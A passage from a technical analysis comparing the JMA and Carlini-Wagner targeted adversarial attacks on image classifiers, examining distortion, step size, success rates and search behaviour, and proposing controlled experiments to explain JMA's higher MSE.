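| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1, 10, 2000 | 75% | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,661.1 | 875 s |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1, 10, 5000 | 82% | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,577.5 | 1,885 s |

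The comparison is fairest where the success rates nearly match, at 81% for JMA and 82% for Carlini-Wagner. At those rates, JMA's MSE was twice as high, so its changes were about 1.4 times as large in Euclidean norm, but it took 7 seconds while Carlini-Wagner took 1,885. With ε = 0.6, JMA succeeded on 98% of the images, and its MSE was more than five times Carlini-Wagner's.

Carlini-Wagner's 82% success rate was probably limited by how long the search ran. The rate was still rising between 2,000 and 5,000 steps, while the MSE hardly changed. Even if each additional image needed an MSE of 10⁻³, reaching 98% would raise Carlini-Wagner's average MSE only to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, about half of JMA's. A longer search might therefore match JMA's success rate with less distortion.

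JMA reaches the target more often for the same amount of gradient computation. On the classifier that covers all 43 types of sign in the dataset, JMA with ε = 0.6 used about 480 backward passes per successful image, while Carlini-Wagner succeeded on only 19% of the images with up to 500 passes. With ε = 0.05, JMA succeeded on 81% of the images using about 2,000 passes, while Carlini-Wagner succeeded on 55% with up to 2,500.

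The difference in running time exaggerates this advantage. Carlini-Wagner's longest search used at most 50,000 passes, about 25 times as many as JMA with ε = 0.05, but took 253 times as long, so some of the difference must come from the software.

Carlini-Wagner's reported iteration counts and times may cover the same part of the search, although Tondi and colleagues say that the counts cover only the final value of c and the times cover the whole search. If the two differed in that way, trying ten values of c should take roughly twice as long per counted iteration as trying five, but every row works out to 0.52 or 0.53 seconds per counted iteration.

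### Does JMA move too many outputs?

In the journal version, Tondi and colleagues say JMA's MSE is higher because JMA tends to change all the output scores, while Carlini-Wagner focuses on raising the target's score. This explanation conflicts with their theorem, which also covers one-hot classifiers.

On a one-hot classifier, JMA's solution gives a positive weight only to rivals that end up tied with the target. When gradients overlap, the other logits also move, but holding them still would require a larger change to the image. In a linear model without pixel limits, no successful attack can make a smaller change than JMA.

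Carlini-Wagner would reach the same minimum in that model if its search ran long enough with a suitable c. It compares the target with one rival at a time but switches rivals as the logits change, so it eventually accounts for every rival that matters.

JMA could still move too many outputs in practice if its solver stopped early, because an unfinished run might leave weight on classes that do not need any. Tondi and colleagues could check this by counting the positive weights at each step and comparing them with an exact solution.

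JMA's results on output codes make the explanation less likely. With ε = 0.05, it succeeded on 93% of traffic signs with an MSE of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ when the classifier used ECOC, compared with 81% and 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ on the one-hot classifier. The comparison is loose because the two networks had different designs and the ECOC version covered only 32 types of sign. Carlini-Wagner's lower average distortion suggests that smaller changes existed for many images on the one-hot network, although its average and JMA's may cover different images. If smaller changes did exist, JMA may have missed them because its linear approximation was less accurate on that network.

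A multi-label test provides more direct evidence. Tondi and colleagues tried to flip 10 of the 20 labels in VOC2012 photographs on an Inception v3 network. At similar success rates, JMA again had the higher MSE:

| Attack | Success | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| JMA | 56% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| ML-CW | 57.5% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

ML-CW has a term for every label, so concentrating on a single output cannot explain its lower distortion. In this test, too, JMA reached a higher success rate with other settings, succeeding on 88% of the images after an average of more than 240 iterations, compared with 72% for ML-CW with up to 5,000 steps.

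On this network, JMA's distortion rose relative to ML-CW's as the number of flips increased. Its MSE was about 0.35 times ML-CW's for two flips, roughly equal for five, and 1.3 times as high for ten. More flips also required more iterations, which gave JMA more chances to move in a poor direction.

However, a long search did not always put JMA at a disadvantage, since its low distortion on ECOC traffic signs came from searches that averaged about 50 small steps.

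### Larger steps on the same images

JMA's distortion and success rate both rise with ε in every row of the traffic-sign table, so the larger average distortion could come from larger steps or from including harder images. A second one-hot test separates these effects better because JMA succeeded on almost every image. It used what Tondi and colleagues call ImageNet2K, the 2,000 largest categories of a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. The network was a vision transformer with 66% accuracy on clean images.

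| ε | Success | MSE | Iterations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 26.6 | 446 s |
| 0.2 | 100% | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 19.2 | 297 s |
| 0.6 | 100% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 13.6 | 179 s |
| 1 | 100% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.1 | 160 s |

From ε = 0.2 to ε = 1, the MSE rose almost sevenfold while the success rate stayed at 100%. Both averages cover the same images, so the increase is not due to harder images. Tondi and colleagues ran no other attack on ImageNet2K, so we cannot tell from this test whether Carlini-Wagner would have distorted these images less.

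They describe the MSE on ImageNet2K as similar to the MSE on traffic signs, but at the same ε it was 20 to 55 times lower. The changes may still have been similar in length, because MSE divides by the number of input values. If the ImageNet2K images were 224 pixels on each side and the traffic signs 32, the MSEs for ε = 0.1 correspond to lengths of about 0.76 for ImageNet2K and 0.80 for traffic signs.

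Large steps can add distortion by carrying the image too far in one direction before JMA recomputes the Jacobian. On traffic signs, JMA with ε = 0.05 took an average of about 45 steps before its final jump, covering a distance of 2.2. With ε = 0.6 it took about 10 steps but covered 6.1. These distances measure the whole path, so they can be much longer than the final change to the image.

The effect of a larger step size ε varies by network. In the easier multi-label test on ViT-B/16, with target labels taken from the dataset, JMA's MSE stayed between 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ as ε rose from 0.05 to 1, and its success rate was always at least 99%.

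Tondi and colleagues recommend avoiding very small steps because the network may be more linear farther from the original image. They say this gives high success with similar distortion, and cite the traffic-sign results as an example. But in those results, the MSE was 2.7 times as high with the largest step as with the smallest. Smaller steps might reduce JMA's distortion, but on traffic signs they also lowered its success rate within 200 iterations.

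### Stopping at the first success

JMA makes little attempt to improve an image once it reaches the target. Suppose the first few steps move an image 0.6 east, and the final jump moves it 0.8 north into the target region. The total change has length 1.0. If the region's boundary runs east to west, 0.8 north of the original image, the shortest change that reaches the region has length 0.8, and its MSE is 36% lower.

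JMA's final search can only shorten the northward jump. Tondi and colleagues describe this search as running between the changed image and the original input, but their printed algorithm goes back only to the image before the last jump. Even searching along the straight line to the original would not help in this example, because the image would leave the target region at once, so the attack has to move west along the boundary instead.

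Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, identify the same problem in DeepFool, which also takes repeated linear steps from the current image. Their attack, FAB, finds the point on the linear approximation of the boundary nearest the current image and the point on it nearest the original, then moves towards a weighted average of the two. In the example, the two points are 0.6 apart, so the average lies further west than JMA's result.

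After each success, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues the search, keeping the smallest successful change. It finishes with a short search along the line to the original. Croce and Hein tested the parts separately on an adversarially trained MNIST network, using L∞ distance. Giving the point nearest the original a weight of up to 10% improved on DeepFool without the backward steps. This weighting also improved the results when the backward steps were included.

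*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) divides the attack into two stages. Its method, boundary projection, first crosses the boundary quickly, then reduces the distortion by moving at right angles to the gradient of the loss, which keeps the image near the boundary. On ImageNet, it found smaller changes in 20 iterations than DDN, an earlier fast attack, found in 100.

According to the same paper, Carlini-Wagner is slow because the image can cross the boundary many times before it settles, and the attack repeats this search for each value of c. JMA saves this time by stopping earlier, but it gives up the chance to reduce the distortion.

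DeepFool also stops early, and in AttackBench it had a high success rate but large distortion. For Euclidean distance, Cinà and colleagues found that one implementation succeeded on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images but had an average optimality score of 40.6%.

Pixel limits could add some distortion too. FAB finds the nearest boundary point that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, while JMA ignores the limits at first and then clips the result. A clipped jump may fall short of the target, so the attack needs more steps. The effect is probably small for most images, since the typical change to a pixel was about 0.013 with ε = 0.05. It could matter more for signs photographed in the dark or in bright sun.

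### Averages over different images

The traffic-sign figures allow a rough check on whether harder images alone explain the larger distortion. If raising ε from 0.05 to 0.6 had no effect on the 81% of images where JMA already succeeded, the additional 17% would need an average MSE of 1.7 × 10⁻³, 11 times that of the others, to bring the overall average to 4.3 × 10⁻⁴. A few images may be that difficult, but the ImageNet2K results make it more likely that larger steps also contributed.

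Equal success rates do not fully solve the problem, since two attacks can succeed on different images. Of 200 images, JMA succeeded on about 162 and Carlini-Wagner on about 164, so both succeeded on at least 126. The table shows what would happen if they shared only 126 images and made equal changes to them.

| Images where JMA succeeded | Number | JMA's average MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner also succeeded | 126 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
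| Carlini-Wagner failed | 36 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All | 162 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

JMA's average distortion would be twice Carlini-Wagner's even though JMA did no worse on any image that both attacks solved. This case is extreme because it requires that the two attacks never fail on the same image. If they mostly failed on the same images, the twofold difference would be real. Tondi and colleagues do not report separate results for the images that both attacks solved.

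JMA's search is probably the main cause of its higher distortion on traffic signs. The ImageNet2K test shows that step size alone can have a large effect, and the algorithm as printed has no step that corrects earlier detours. It is unknown how much of the twofold difference comes from the search and how much from different images.

### A test that would separate the causes

Plotting success rate against distortion would compare the two attacks on traffic signs more fully. Carlini-Wagner would probably succeed more often at small distortion limits, and JMA at limits large enough for its success rate of up to 98% to matter.

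Cinà and colleagues' procedure is a good starting point. It identifies each image by a hash, a short code computed from the pixels, so that every attack gets the same sample. It also records the smallest successful change found at any time, even if the attack later returns a larger one. A targeted version would also have to give both attacks the same target for each image.

With 2,000 classes, computing a single Jacobian would use all 2,000 passes that AttackBench allows. But a program can compute several rows of the Jacobian at once, so the number of passes overstates the time required. Researchers should report both passes and running time, using equally well-optimised software.

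The comparison should also use images whose pixels are rounded to whole levels, as ordinary image files require. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues do this because recent attacks make changes small enough for rounding to matter. On ImageNet2K, JMA's root-mean-square change with ε = 0.1 was about half a level on the 0-to-255 scale. Rounding could erase much of that change, and JMA's printed algorithm has no rounding step.

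Running JMA with all four step sizes on each traffic sign and keeping the smallest successful change would improve the results, and would take only about half a minute per image if failed runs used all 200 iterations. The success rate would be at least 98%, and no image would have a larger change than in the best single run. If the distortion fell sharply, a poor choice of ε would explain much of the difference from Carlini-Wagner.

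Researchers could separate the effects of the objective and the search by testing four versions of the attack. Two would use JMA's weights for all the rivals, and two would use only the strongest rival. Within each pair, one version would stop at the first success, and the other would continue along the boundary to reduce distortion. All four would use the same step sizes, pixel limits and computing time.

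The researchers would then compare the changes image by image, using only images on which all four versions succeeded, and report the failures separately. If the extra distortion comes from moving all the scores, JMA's weights should produce larger changes with either search. If it comes from stopping too soon, continuing along the boundary should shrink the changes for both objectives and remove most of the difference from Carlini-Wagner.

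A simpler experiment could start from the images that JMA has produced. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) describes an attack that begins with any adversarial image, including one from another attack, and follows the boundary towards the original. If this refinement reduced JMA's MSE to Carlini-Wagner's level on the traffic signs that both attacks had solved, JMA would have reached the right region but stopped too soon. If the MSE stayed about twice as high, JMA had probably reached a part of the boundary with no short path to Carlini-Wagner's smaller change.
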